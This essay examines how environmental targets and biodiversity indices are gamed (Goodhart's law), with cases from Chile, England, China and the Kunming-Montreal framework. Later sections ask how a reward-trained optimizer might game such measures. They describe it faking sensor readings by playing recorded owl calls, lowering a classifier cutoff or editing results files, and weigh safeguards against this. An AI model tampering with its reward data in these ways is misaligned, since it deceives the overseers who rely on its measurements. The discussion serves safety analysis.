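A broader experiment would use an index as a program's reward, such as the Living Planet Index for a sample of monitored populations, while researchers tracked every organism in the simulation. The program could cull, restock and introduce species as well as protect land. Researchers would then increase the amount of optimization and see whether the index kept rising after the unmonitored species began to decline. For comparison, they would train one program that could only choose which sites to protect and another whose reward came from the full record of organisms. They would also need to run the highest-scoring plans in a second simulator built by another team. Otherwise the results might reflect a bug in the first simulator, such as deer that can breed without eating, rather than a property of the index.

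## What happened when policy rewarded these measures

Governments and companies have many more ways to raise a score than the programs that plan nature reserves, which can do little except choose sites. Governments and companies can also redraw boundaries, plant trees, hire their own surveyors and argue over definitions. Several measures of nature have carried rewards or penalties for long enough to show how people respond.

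### Protected area

In 2010 the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to protect 17 percent of the world's land and fresh water and 10 percent of its seas by 2020. The main incentive was reputation, since the treaty doesn't fine countries that fall short. By 2019 protected areas had grown from 14.1 to 15.3 percent of land and fresh water outside Antarctica, and from 2.9 to 7.5 percent of the sea.

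The target also called for protected areas to be well managed, connected and representative of different ecosystems. Barnes, Glew and colleagues, in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, argue that governments concentrated on area because it is simple and cheap to measure. They report that new protected areas had improved representation of the world's ecosystems no more than randomly placed ones would have. Only 30 percent of marine protected areas had enough capacity for effective management.

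Barnes and colleagues see area targets as an example of Goodhart's law, because they reward governments for protecting large places that nobody else wants. Suppose a country is 1,000 square kilometers short of its target. It could protect that much remote desert, where nothing threatens the wildlife, and meet the target without preventing any loss, which would be a case of causal Goodhart. If it instead protected 200 square kilometers of lowland forest that farmers were clearing at 2 percent a year, it would save about 37 square kilometers of forest over a decade but still be 800 short of the target.

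The evidence that the target caused this behavior is weak. Barnes and colleagues wrote a commentary and did not compare countries with and without a target, and governments were already favoring high, remote land for protection before 2010. The target may only have failed to change that preference. Its successor also includes a figure for area, 30 percent by 2030, which governments can still pursue by protecting high, remote land.

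### Plantations counted as forest

The Bonn Challenge, a voluntary international campaign that began in 2011, aims to restore 350 million hectares of forest by 2030. *Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon* (Lewis, Wheeler and Mitchard, 2019) examined the plans of the 24 countries that had published details under this and similar schemes. Plantations of commercial trees made up 45 percent of the pledged area, and agroforestry, which mixes trees with crops, made up another 21 percent. Countries planned to let natural forest return on only 34 percent. Another count puts the combined share of plantations and agroforestry at 79 percent.

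Plantations qualify as forests because the United Nations' usual definition requires only half a hectare of land, trees at least 5 meters tall and a canopy covering more than 10 percent of the ground. A eucalyptus crop that a paper company fells every ten years can meet this definition. Lewis and colleagues estimate that 350 million hectares of natural forest would absorb 42 billion metric tons of carbon by 2100, while the same area of plantations would absorb only 1.1 billion. These are pledges rather than planted trees, and governments that wanted timber might have planned the plantations anyway.

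Chile provides better evidence, because researchers have simulated its land use with and without a planting subsidy. From 1974 to 2012, the government offered landowners 75 percent of the cost of planting trees. The law restricted payments for land that had been native forest, but officials enforced the restriction poorly. Some owners temporarily converted native forest to farmland so they could claim the subsidy, a case of adversarial Goodhart. The table shows the subsidy's estimated effects between 1986 and 2011, compared with no subsidy.

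| | Subsidy as enforced | Subsidy with no payments for clearing native forest |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations | +42,000 ha | +29,000 ha |
| Native forest | −12,000 ha | −2,000 ha |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground (metric tons) | −46,000, give or take 87,000 | +573,000, give or take 84,000 |

As enforced, the subsidy increased tree cover by about 30,000 hectares, but it reduced native forest and probably biodiversity. It had no clear effect on carbon. A native forest in Chile typically has 14 to 41 percent more plant species than a comparable plantation. Native forest shrank, much as the unmapped forest did on the imaginary island, because it competed for land with something that earned a reward.

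The subsidy accounted for only 3.3 percent of the growth in plantations, since most planting would have been profitable without it. Better enforcement would have prevented about 78 percent of the estimated harm to biodiversity, so most of that harm came through a loophole that the law was meant to close.

### Which salmon count

Hatcheries breed salmon in tanks and release the young into rivers, so an agency judged by the number of fish can raise that number without repairing any streams. In the 1990s, the American government listed Oregon's wild coastal coho salmon as threatened. The listing left out several hatchery stocks, although the responsible agency had decided that they belonged to the same biological group. In *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans* (2001), a federal judge ruled that the agency could not protect only part of a group it had defined as one unit.

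A river with 1,000 wild coho and 20,000 from a hatchery seems to have plenty of salmon if hatchery fish count equally, but the population might collapse if the hatchery closed. The agency responded in 2005 with a policy that judges hatchery fish by whether they help wild populations sustain themselves, and an appeals court upheld it in 2009. The dispute shows how much can depend on a counting rule, but it isn't evidence that anyone released fish to get the species off the list, because hatcheries had long existed to supply fishing and make up for dams.

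### Biodiversity units in England

Since February 2024, most new developments in England have had to increase the biodiversity value of their land by 10 percent and maintain the gain for at least 30 years. The policy is called biodiversity net gain, and developers need to comply to build. According to the National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024), the government uses habitat as a proxy for biodiversity. A surveyor scores each patch of habitat with the formula

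units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance.

Distinctiveness scores the habitat type's rarity and conservation value from 2 for common habitats, such as heavily farmed grassland, to 8 for the most valuable. Condition runs from 1 for poor to 3 for good. Strategic significance can add as much as 15 percent for habitats that fit local plans. New habitats count for fewer units than existing ones, to allow for delays and the risk of failure.

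Suppose a developer buys 10 hectares of farmed grassland in poor condition, which is worth 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 units. The developer builds on 7 hectares and promises to turn the other 3 into richer grassland, with a distinctiveness of 4, in good condition. That is worth 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 units, or 24 if a third is deducted for delay and risk. With 24 units, the developer can report a 20 percent gain after building on most of the site.

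*Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues, 2021) collected plans from six councils that had adopted similar rules before the national policy began. Together, the plans would reduce the area of green space by 34 percent but increase biodiversity units by 20.5 percent. Much of the lost land was farmland, so a smaller area of better habitat could be an improvement for wildlife, but only if developers created that habitat and the units accurately measured its ecological value.

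### Whether the units measure wildlife

The biodiversity units used in England's planning policy seem to reflect plant diversity. At 24 sites with long wildlife records, they matched the diversity of plants but not of birds or butterflies, according to the University of Cambridge's *No evidence England's new biodiversity boost planning policy will help birds*. Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025), in *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, trapped ground invertebrates on grassland and arable land in southern England. They found no reliable relationship between a habitat's score and the number of invertebrates or species. Seven nationally scarce species turned up about as often in low-scoring habitats as in high-scoring ones. With only 14 patches of land in one year and 22 in the next, the study could have missed a modest relationship,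 but it would probably have detected a strong one.

Surveyors also disagree about the scores. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues gave seven grassland experts the survey notes for 13 patches from the early plans, and the experts agreed with both the recorded habitat type and its condition only 31 percent of the time. Calling a field "modified grassland" instead of "other neutral grassland" halves its starting value and therefore the number of units the developer must replace. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues note that clients may implicitly pressure consultants to report low starting values. Giving in to that pressure would be adversarial Goodhart, but the disagreement alone does not show that consultants did so.

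Honest mistakes can also produce a gain on paper. Suppose a habitat stays in poor condition, but each survey has a 30 percent chance of rating it moderate, which doubles its score.

| Rating before | Rating after | Probability | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 49% | 0 |
| Poor | Moderate | 21% | +100% |
| Moderate | Poor | 21% | −50% |
| Moderate | Moderate | 9% | 0 |

The average recorded change is 10.5 percent, slightly more than the law requires, although nothing has changed. *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*, by Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues, reports the same kind of bias in simulations of repeated surveys. The researchers also had 155 ecologists rate habitats from photographs and videos. For some habitats, the ecologists' error rates were high enough to produce a 10 percent gain where there was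 none, though ratings from a screen may be less accurate than ratings in the field.

This bias affects the average of the percentages, not the total number of units. In the example, the expected total is the same before and after, so the errors would largely cancel out across a large region. They matter more if the government counts how many sites passed, because a disproportionate number of the passing sites will have errors in their favor, an effect called regressional Goodhart.

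### Exemptions and missing hedgehog holes

A developer can also avoid the measurement altogether. *BNG in Small Developments* (Dickie, Couchman and Beattie, 2025), which a nature charity commissioned, estimates that 87 percent of the 101,728 planning applications in the policy's first full year were exempt. Exempt applications were mostly small, and removing the exemptions would roughly double the area of approved development that the policy covers.

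One exemption is for developments that affect less than 25 square meters of habitat and no priority habitat. The Wildlife Trusts' *BNG Myth Busters Briefing* (2026) says the government meant it for things like "street furniture or boundary walls." Yet about 40 percent of applications for sites larger than half a hectare claimed it. On a half-hectare site, 25 square meters is 0.5 percent of the land.

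Dickie and colleagues call this a widespread compliance failure but do not know whether it results from misuse, confusion or poor monitoring. They found no sign that developers were shrinking their sites to qualify for exemptions. The Planning Advisory Service's *De Minimis Exemption (BNG)* (2025) confirms that councils receive applications that wrongly claim the exemption, and calls some early confusion inevitable. In The Developer's *Is an abuse of exemptions holding back biodiversity net gain*, Nick White of Natural England, the government's conservation agency, says that the definition was unclear until officials clarified it and that many projects really are tiny. A large site can also qualify legitimately if the work affects only existing buildings. The high rate is therefore good evidence that the rule is weak, but it does not show how many people exploited it on purpose.

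In December 2025 the government announced that it would widen the exemptions to cover developments of up to 0.2 hectares, as quoted in Mondaq's *Biodiversity net gain for minor, medium and brownfield development and NSIPs*. A threshold based on site size is harder to misread than one based on impact size, but it gives developers a reason to divide a site into smaller ones.

Developers may also never create the habitats they promise. The University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife* describes a survey of 42 new estates where developers had installed only half of the ecological features that planning permission required. Three-quarters of the bat and bird boxes were missing, as were 83 percent of the hedgehog highways, small gaps that let hedgehogs pass between gardens. These estates predate the mandatory policy, so the survey measures how well councils enforced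 earlier promises.

The National Audit Office's *Risks to the long-term effectiveness of new biodiversity net gain scheme* lists enforcement by councils among the scheme's main uncertainties. Duffus (2025), in *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview*, explains that a public register lists habitats created away from the building site, while smaller on-site gains may go unrecorded. In the early plans, 95 percent of units came from land developers managed in or beside their sites. By June 2025, landowners had sold less than 2 percent of the registered land as offsets.

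Duffus also reports that most of the new habitats are types that mature quickly, such as grassland, rather than woodland or wetland. The formula deducts more units for habitats that take longer to establish. This is a sensible allowance for risk, but it also favors habitats that mature quickly.

### Counting hectares of action

England also has a legal target to create or restore more than 500,000 hectares of wildlife-rich habitat outside protected sites by the end of 2042 (Natural England, 2026). *A shared picture of progress* (Howard, 2026) reported in May 2026 that action had been taken on 77,638 hectares since January 2023, nearly double the figure published a year earlier. But the new figure includes data from more organizations, so the increase does not show how much habitat was added that year. A hectare also counts once work on it has begun, whether or not the habitat later thrives.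 Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the figure, but a ministry that needed to show progress could raise it just by finding more records.

### Newton's warning about the Red List Index

The Red List Index gives each species 0 points if it is of least concern, 1 if near threatened, 2 if vulnerable, 3 if endangered, 4 if critically endangered and 5 if extinct. For n species,

index = 1 − total points / (5 × n),

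so the index is 1 if every species is of least concern and 0 if all are extinct.

*Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (Newton, 2011) predicted that using this index as a policy target could distort both conservation work and the assessments behind the index. The formula could distort conservation work because it counts every step between categories equally, including the last step to extinction. With ten species, an agency could let one critically endangered species die out, move two others from vulnerable to near threatened, and still raise the index by 0.02. If the vulnerable species were cheaper to help, an agency judged by the index would have reason to choose this plan.

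The second distortion would come from the assessors, who need judgment to classify species with few records. The index is supposed to reflect only real changes in risk, so when biologists reclassify a species because they have learned more about it, analysts correct its earlier rating too. But someone must decide which changes are real, and an official under pressure could present the findings of a better survey as a recovery. Newton therefore called for systems to prevent manipulation of both the indicators and the assessments.

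The index has shown little sign of inflated scores since then. For Australia's birds it fell from 0.927 in 1990 to 0.896 in 2020, and it registered improvements where conservationists had eradicated invasive predators. For sharks and rays it has fallen by 19 percent since the 1970s. These declines are evidence against large-scale manipulation, but they could also mean that nobody has had enough to gain from a better score. They do not show whether money has shifted toward species that are cheap to reclassify. Researchers could check this by comparing spending on species near a category's threshold with spending on species far from it, before and after governments adopted the index to measure their progress.

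### Whether an imperfect target is better than none

Some rewards have worked as intended. Lewis and colleagues credit Costa Rica with pioneering laws and incentives that help natural forest return, and say such policies can increase forest cover rapidly. The results differed from Chile's partly because of what the government paid for. When a payment is for letting native trees grow back, it is harder for landowners to qualify by planting eucalyptus.

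England's policy has also had benefits. Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026), based on a survey, focus groups and interviews, finds that the policy already leads developers to consider ecology earlier and in a more standardized way. Too few developments were complete to judge the effect on wildlife. England's environmental watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection (2025), supports the policy's core aim. The early plans would create or improve 468 hectares of habitat, while the best previous estimate of all offsets ever created in England was 53 hectares.

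Defenders of such targets can fairly say that critics should compare outcomes with and without the policy. The 34 percent loss of green space in the early plans is instead the difference between the land before and after building. Without the policy, developers would probably have built most of the same houses and promised less habitat. To show that the policy did harm, critics would have to show that it made damaging projects easier to approve or displaced something better.

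Barnes and colleagues argue that once institutions adopt an indicator, the actions it promotes come to seem like the right solution and crowd out alternatives that may work better. They also suggest that each new protected area uses up some of the public's limited goodwill toward conservation. In Chile, the simulations suggest that native forest would have been better off with no subsidy than with the one the government ran. But they also suggest that a properly enforced subsidy would have stored more carbon than no subsidy, with a small loss of native forest. An imperfect target is therefore sometimes better than none, and enforcement can matter as much as the choice of measure.

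### From developers to a strong optimizer

These cases are most useful as a list of weaknesses. People with ordinary budgets found cheap land, loose definitions, generous exemptions and promises that nobody checked. A strong optimizer could find them too, and would probably use them early because they take little effort to exploit.

The cases provide much less evidence about where an optimizer would stop. English developers try to build houses at a profit, and biodiversity units are a condition they must meet, not something they try to maximize. Leaving out hedgehog holes saves them money, whereas a program rewarded for hedgehog holes would put one in every fence in the country, including fences with no hedgehogs nearby.

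A program that maximized England's total units would cover as much of the country as possible with whichever top-scoring habitat it could establish most reliably, perhaps lowland meadow, which no developer has done. A hectare of farmed grassland in poor condition is worth 2 units, while a hectare of the most distinctive habitat, in good condition and in a place that fits local plans, is worth up to 8 × 3 × 1.15 = 27.6 before deductions. Like the additive score that favored an all-wetland island, the formula gives no credit for variety. The program might even fell deciduous woods, which have a distinctiveness of 6, to make room. The policy's trading rules are meant to prevent such swaps, but they are separate from the score.

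A program might also game a measure that people did not. An assessor who never inflates a Red List rating may be honest, afraid of colleagues' criticism or unrewarded for cheating, and none of these reasons would necessarily apply to a program. Conversely, some human failures come from confusion or a shortage of staff, which might not affect a capable program. Such a program would interpret the 25-square-meter rule correctly, but whether it followed the rule would depend on what its target rewarded.

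## Automated monitoring and the integrity of measurement

In England, surveyors often disagree about the condition of a field, and the developers who hire them may prefer certain results. Automatic sensors could reduce both problems and collect far more data than people can, but they also create new opportunities for error and manipulation.

### From an owl's call to an index

The path from nature to an index has four steps:

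1. A sensor records something, as when a microphone in a forest picks up an owl's call.
2. A classifier, a program that assigns labels, names the species.
3. A statistical model turns the labels into an estimate, such as the share of sites where owls live.
4. Analysts combine the estimates for many species into an index.

The choices people make when processing recordings affect the resulting index. *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions* describes running BirdNET, a widely used classifier of bird sounds, on nearly 10 million three-second clips. BirdNET gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers first kept every label that scored at least 0.1, then set a separate cutoff for each species. A higher cutoff removes more false detections but also discards more correct ones, so moving it can change an index even when nothing in the forest has changed.

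BirdNET covers more than 6,500 bird species, and *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* reports that it can match human experts in a European city. Google DeepMind's Perch covers 14,597 species, including frogs and insects. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested the model on field recordings from the Americas, and its top prediction was correct 66.5 percent of the time.

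Google's SpeciesNet is a leading classifier for photographs from camera traps, which animals trigger by moving. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports that it detects 99.4 percent of the images that contain animals. It names a species 83 percent of the time, and 94.5 percent of those names are correct, so it gives the right species about 78 percent of the time.

Environmental DNA, the genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil or air, can reveal species that nobody sees or hears. But a water sample gives only a rough estimate of how many fish a river holds, and the DNA may have drifted from upstream. Satellite models can map forests across continents, but they detect few animals directly, so intactness maps infer the state of wildlife from land use.

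### Accuracy at new sites

Classifiers usually do best on images like those they learned from. A fixed camera photographs the same background thousands of times, so a classifier can learn to associate a species with a particular tree stump. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a Canadian study in which accuracy fell from 95.6 percent at the training locations to 68.7 percent at new ones. The classifiers in that study also found only 75 percent of the images of species with fewer than 500 training images, compared with 97 percent for species with more than 1,000.

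Sound classifiers have the same difficulty. *A strongly annotated passive acoustic dataset for tropical bird monitoring* (2026) tested a bird detector on five groups of recordings from Colombia. Of the sounds it labeled as birds, 14 percent were something else in the best group and 47 percent in the worst.

Fergus tested SpeciesNet and three other classifiers on 20,212 British images. SpeciesNet gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty picture, 59 percent of the time. Many of its other answers named a broader group, such as "rabbit and hare family," and counting some of these as correct raised the figure to 73.4 percent. A version of the French classifier DeepFaune that Fergus had adapted to British wildlife reached 90.6 percent.

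Even this version failed on the rarest species in the test. The images included three of red squirrels and three of muntjac, a small deer, and none of the four classifiers identified any of them correctly. Six images are too few to show how often a program would miss these animals. The false positives are better evidence, because the adapted version labeled 242 images as muntjac and was wrong every time. Most of those images showed roe deer, so a muntjac index based on these labels would mostly have tracked roe deer.

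Overall accuracy can hide such failures. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) tested a general-purpose image classifier that was right 62 percent of the time. The classifier identified 48 of the 90 species with at least 90 percent accuracy but never identified 26 others.

Accuracy also changes over time, even at a single camera. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier called BioCLIP 2 on 546 camera traps. Its accuracy exceeded 90 percent at 161 cameras but was between 50 and 80 percent at 162. Retraining it on each camera's earlier images could make it less accurate, because the seasons changed the background and some species had appeared only a few times. Across 20 cameras, simple retraining lowered average accuracy from 75.8 to 53.2 percent, while a more careful method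 raised it to 82.2 percent. If analysts don't correct for such shifts, a change in the classifier's accuracy can raise or lower an index even when the wildlife has not changed.

### Why a rare species can look common

Suppose a frog lives at 1 percent of sites. A detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity will report the frog at 95 percent of the sites where it lives and, wrongly, at 5 percent of the sites where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 sites, that is about 9.5 of the 10 with the frog and 49.5 of the 990 without it. The frog will seem to live at 5.9 percent of sites, nearly six times the true figure.

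| Sites with the frog | Sites where the detector reports it | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 68% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 95% |

The same detector that works well for a common species is nearly useless for a rare one. If the rare frog died out, its apparent presence would fall only from 5.9 to 5.0 percent, which an analyst could easily mistake for random variation.

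A statistician who knows the error rates can recover the true figure:

true presence = (apparent presence − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Here that gives (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 1 percent. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. If the real rate is 6 percent and the statistician assumes 5, the estimate is 2.1 percent, more than double the true value. That one-point error in the assumed rate is small compared with the differences between sites in the Colombian recordings.

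Continuous recording makes the problem harder because a microphone that runs all week produces 201,600 three-second clips. If errors were independent, keeping the chance of a false alarm below 1 percent for the week would require an error rate below one in 20 million clips. *Divergent responses of native predators to severe wildfire and biological invasion* describes how researchers met the 1 percent standard for forest owls. They used a customized version of BirdNET and set the cutoffs by checking at least 200 hours of recordings by hand for each species each year. At that rate, 100 species would take 20,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time workers.

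### Staged readings and false records

A reading can mislead because of an honest error, because someone changed conditions only where the sensor measures them, or because someone altered the record.

Officials in some Chinese cities have had water sprayed around air-quality monitors, which cleans the air at the sensor but hardly anywhere else. A wildlife manager could similarly put bird feeders beside every microphone in a forest. The recordings would be genuine but would no longer represent the rest of the forest.

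The best evidence of altered records also comes from China's air monitors. According to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), the central government rewarded local governments for meeting pollution targets, and local governments reported their own progress. The central government then introduced automatic monitoring, on different days in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and after each switch, since actual pollution should not have jumped on that day. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher.

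According to a summary from the American Economic Association, the estimated change was positive in more than 70 percent of cities, though only 33 of the increases were statistically significant on their own. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities, which would be hard to explain if the increases arose only because new instruments gave higher readings than old ones. Tampering continued after automation, and a Chinese court later convicted officials in Xi'an who had stuffed cotton into the air intakes of automatic monitors.

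False wildlife records now include AI-generated images. In *The Creatures Born From Code*, Ryan describes an image of a rare willow tit at a Scottish bird feeder that excited birdwatchers in November 2025, until the ecologist Alexander Lees noticed its deformed feet and beak. Users have also posted images of invented mantises on iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife photographs.

Some false records are accidental. Lees and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to make a photograph of a South American oriole "look better," and the result closely resembled a red-winged blackbird, a North American species. An iNaturalist user had innocently made the same kind of edit, which briefly gave Brazil its first record of that blackbird.

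Few cases are known. The Next Web reports that researchers have found several hundred suspect images across three wildlife archives, including iNaturalist, which holds more than 610 million images. The true number is unknown because the best fakes are the least likely to be noticed. Even a few could matter for rare species, since one accepted photograph can add a species to a country's list. All these cases involve pictures, but eBird, a birdwatching database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, also bans synthetic sound. Its example of unacceptable audio, however, is a real recording that someone filtered too heavily. False images could also damage later measurements, because eBird's archive supplies the training data for identification programs.

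Written records are easier to invent than pictures. In *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Streby and three anonymous colleagues (2026) report that they submitted false sightings to eBird in 2017 from 196 imaginary birdwatchers. eBird accepted all 19,295 sightings of species that its filters classed as expected for the place and time of year. It also accepted 27 of 93 sightings that were slightly unexpected.

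Streby and colleagues go much further than their evidence when they conclude that the database almost entirely reflects eBird's own expectations. In a comment on *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Alexander Lin-Moore objects that its long discussion rests on four numbers, and that eBird kept out most of the records its filters flagged. Outside checks also give eBird some support. UC Davis' *Can Citizen Science be Trusted?* reports that volunteers' records reliably capture bird migration in northern California and Nevada. *Same view through a different lens* (Robinson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) found that eBird's population trends agree with those of a separate North American survey in some cases but not others. The audit does establish that the filters test whether a sighting is plausible, not whether it happened. A program could therefore inflate bird numbers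 by submitting thousands of false but ordinary sightings that nobody would question.

### Why an optimizer might alter the reading

A program rewarded for the number of owl calls that BirdNET reports from a forest could protect old trees and wait decades for more owls to nest in them. It could also play recorded calls through a speaker, lower the confidence cutoff from 0.9 to 0.1, or type a larger number into the results file. These methods take less time and fewer resources than growing trees, and they can raise the reward further. Because a forest can support only so many owls and the file can contain any number, a strong optimizer that had already filled the forest with owls could still raise its reward by editing the file.

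If a program's reward were the number of muntjac that Fergus's classifier reported, it might not need to tamper with anything to raise that number. It could attract more roe deer to the cameras, and the classifier would mistake some of them for muntjac. Such errors roughly cancel out in an ordinary survey, but they can inflate the count when a program searches for the conditions that produce them.

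A program's incentive to falsify sensor readings depends on how people define its target. If its goal were to increase the number of living owls, and it treated readings only as evidence of that number, false readings would not help it, and it would have a reason to keep its sensors accurate. But people who train a program by rewarding it usually have only readings to base the reward on. A program trained this way could come to pursue high readings instead of owls, and the two goals would look the same until it had a chance to tamper with the readings.

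### Safeguards and their costs

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends asking who can change the data. The most direct safeguard is to ensure that no one who benefits from the score can do so. The jump in China's pollution figures suggests that this can make a large difference, and the cotton in Xi'an shows that the safeguard must cover the sensor as well as the report. Whoever takes the measurements must also have no stake in the result. Manheim warns that managers who are judged by the results may help undermine the system.

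Random, unannounced surveys are best at detecting widespread tampering. Suppose a program falsifies the readings at 50 of 1,000 sites, and inspectors visit 60 sites at random. If a visit always exposes a false reading, they have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If the program falsifies only five sites, the chance drops to 27 percent. The visits must be hard to predict, or the program could restore accurate readings before the inspectors arrive.

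Held-out sites, whose locations the program doesn't know, can reveal staged improvements. If birds increase by 20 percent at the known sites and by 2 percent at the secret ones, the program has probably concentrated on the places it expected people to measure. But secrecy is hard to maintain. Manheim notes that people can gradually infer a secret measure from the rewards they receive, and a capable program might do so faster. Test data can also leak by accident. Fergus found 1,039 of the British test images in the classifier's training archive and had to remove every sequence that contained one.

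Adding sensors helps only if the same trick cannot fool them all. Manheim points out that testing students in more subjects does nothing to stop cheating on tests. Similarly, ten microphones around one loudspeaker would all record the same fake owl call. Combining a microphone with environmental DNA sampling would make deception harder, because the program would need to fake both the call and the DNA, but collecting and analyzing the samples costs more. If both results go into a database that the program can edit, the DNA sampling adds no protection.

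Keeping physical samples lets people check a record long afterward, which is impossible when a recording has been deleted. In the early 1700s the London chemist James Petiver described a new yellow butterfly with blue moons on its wings, and Carl Linnaeus later included it in a book of rare insects. Ryan recounts how the Danish entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius eventually examined the specimen and found that someone had painted the moons onto a common brimstone. The forgery lasted for decades, but Fabricius could expose it because the specimen had been kept.

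These safeguards have mostly faced officials, students and hobbyists. A strong optimizer might find weaknesses that these people missed, so the evidence favors using several safeguards together over relying on any one.

### What accurate data cannot fix

Better monitoring reduces measurement errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice of what to measure. Even with perfect sensors, a program rewarded for the number of bird species in a reserve would still gain by flying in birds from other continents. A program could still raise the Living Planet Index by culling and restocking the fish in a lake, even if every fish were counted correctly.

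Cheap sensors can, however, make it practical to include species that an index now ignores. So far they extend coverage unevenly. Birds account for 89 percent of the recordings that van Merriënboer and colleagues used to train Perch, and mammals for 1 percent. Plants, fungi and earthworms make no calls, so an index built mainly on sound would not directly reward keeping them.

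## Bounded targets, floors and several measures at once

Limiting a target might stop a program from pushing a measure too far, which better monitoring cannot do. A program fully meets a bounded target once it reaches a stated level, such as 60 bird species in a reserve, whereas under an open-ended target more always counts as better. The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework includes both kinds of target.

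### The framework's goals and targets

The framework's four goals for 2050 concern the state of nature (Goal A), its sustainable use (Goal B), the fair sharing of benefits from genetic resources (Goal C), and the money and skills needed (Goal D). The 23 targets for 2030 cover threats to biodiversity, people's needs, and tools for carrying out the plan. Mongabay's *Nations adopt Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022) reported criticism of the framework's vague language and unquantified targets. The table sorts some of the main commitments, based on the text in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP15* (2022).

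| Commitment | Kind | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Halt human-caused extinction of known threatened species (Goal A) | Bounded, at zero | What to do about species nobody has assessed |
| Cut the extinction rate and risk of all species tenfold by 2050 (Goal A) | Bounded | The starting rate |
| Have at least 30 percent of degraded ecosystems under effective restoration (Target 2) | Bounded | What counts as degraded |
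| Effectively conserve at least 30 percent of land and of sea (Target 3) | Bounded | What counts as effective |
| Cut harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year (Target 18) | Bounded | Which subsidies are harmful |
| Minimize the impact of climate change on biodiversity (Target 8) | Open-ended | When to stop |
| Significantly increase green and blue space in cities (Target 12) | Vague | How much is significant |

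Even a bounded target can leave much room for interpretation. The Convention's first announcement of the agreement, also titled *COP15*, put the extinction rate at tens to hundreds of times its average over the past 10 million years. If the true rate is 50 times the average, a tenfold cut would bring it down to 5 times. A program that assumed a starting rate of 500 times the average could report success at 50 times without preventing any extinctions.

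### What the Yerevan review found

In October 2026 governments completed their first global review of the framework in Yerevan. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that the 2030 targets "will not be achieved" unless countries rapidly accelerate their efforts. The governments' response, the Yerevan Pathway, prioritizes reforming harmful subsidies and increasing support for developing countries, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity.

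*CBD COP17* (Varshney, 2026) says that one target, Target 8 on climate change, is on course. But the Convention on Biological Diversity's July summary found no target with a fully positive picture, and countries rated only 43 percent of their own national targets under Target 8 as on track. The more cautious reading is more convincing, because Target 8 says "minimize", which sets no level that the world could be on course to reach.

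Progress toward the numerical targets is easier to check. Geo News' *Countries still way behind on UN biodiversity targets, shows research* (2026), citing Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026), reports that formal protection covers 20 percent of land and 10 percent of the sea. If governments kept all their existing pledges, those shares would reach about 26 and 13 percent by 2030.

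Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar (2026) report in *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* that countries recorded $186.4 billion in biodiversity funding over four years, against a target of $200 billion a year. Only 22 countries had put a value on their harmful subsidies, which averaged $67 billion a year in total. Abolishing all of these would achieve less than a seventh of the targeted $500 billion cut. The worldwide total is probably trillions of dollars, so the main obstacle to checking this target is that most governments have not counted their harmful subsidies.

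### Nature positive and the dispute over offsets

Many companies and governments sum up the framework's aim as "nature positive." The Nature Positive Initiative's *What is Nature Positive* defines this as halting and reversing nature loss by 2030, measured from 2020, and achieving full recovery by 2050. Under this definition, the world should have more nature in 2030 than in 2020.

IUCN's *The nature-positive goal and the mitigation hierarchy* (2025) stresses that this goal is absolute, whereas developers usually promise "no net loss" or "net gain" relative to what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a region had 1,000 hectares of forest in 2020 and farmers were expected to clear 200 of them by 2030. A mining company clears 50 hectares that the farmers would have left alone, and pays to protect 50 that they would have cleared. The region ends with 800 hectares, as it would have without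 the mine, so the company has achieved no net loss even though the region has lost a fifth of its forest.

A relative target also rewards pessimistic forecasts. In *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, Maron, von Hase and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to exaggerate the danger to the land they protect, because this increases the benefit they can claim. A program rewarded for averted losses could even create the danger itself, for instance by building a road to a remote forest and then protecting the trees from loggers. Measuring against a fixed baseline removes the incentive to exaggerate or create danger.

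Whether a gain in one place may make up for a loss in another is a separate question. In *Nature positive must incorporate, not undermine, the mitigation hierarchy*, Maron, Quétier and colleagues insist that developers first avoid damage, then minimize it, then repair it, and only then offset what is left by helping the same species or ecosystem elsewhere. For species close to extinction, they accept only avoidance. They criticize the Australian government's "Nature Positive Plan," which would have relaxed the like-for-like rule and let some developers pay into a fund instead. Under such a plan, a rare parrot could keep losing habitat while the fund paid for easier projects.

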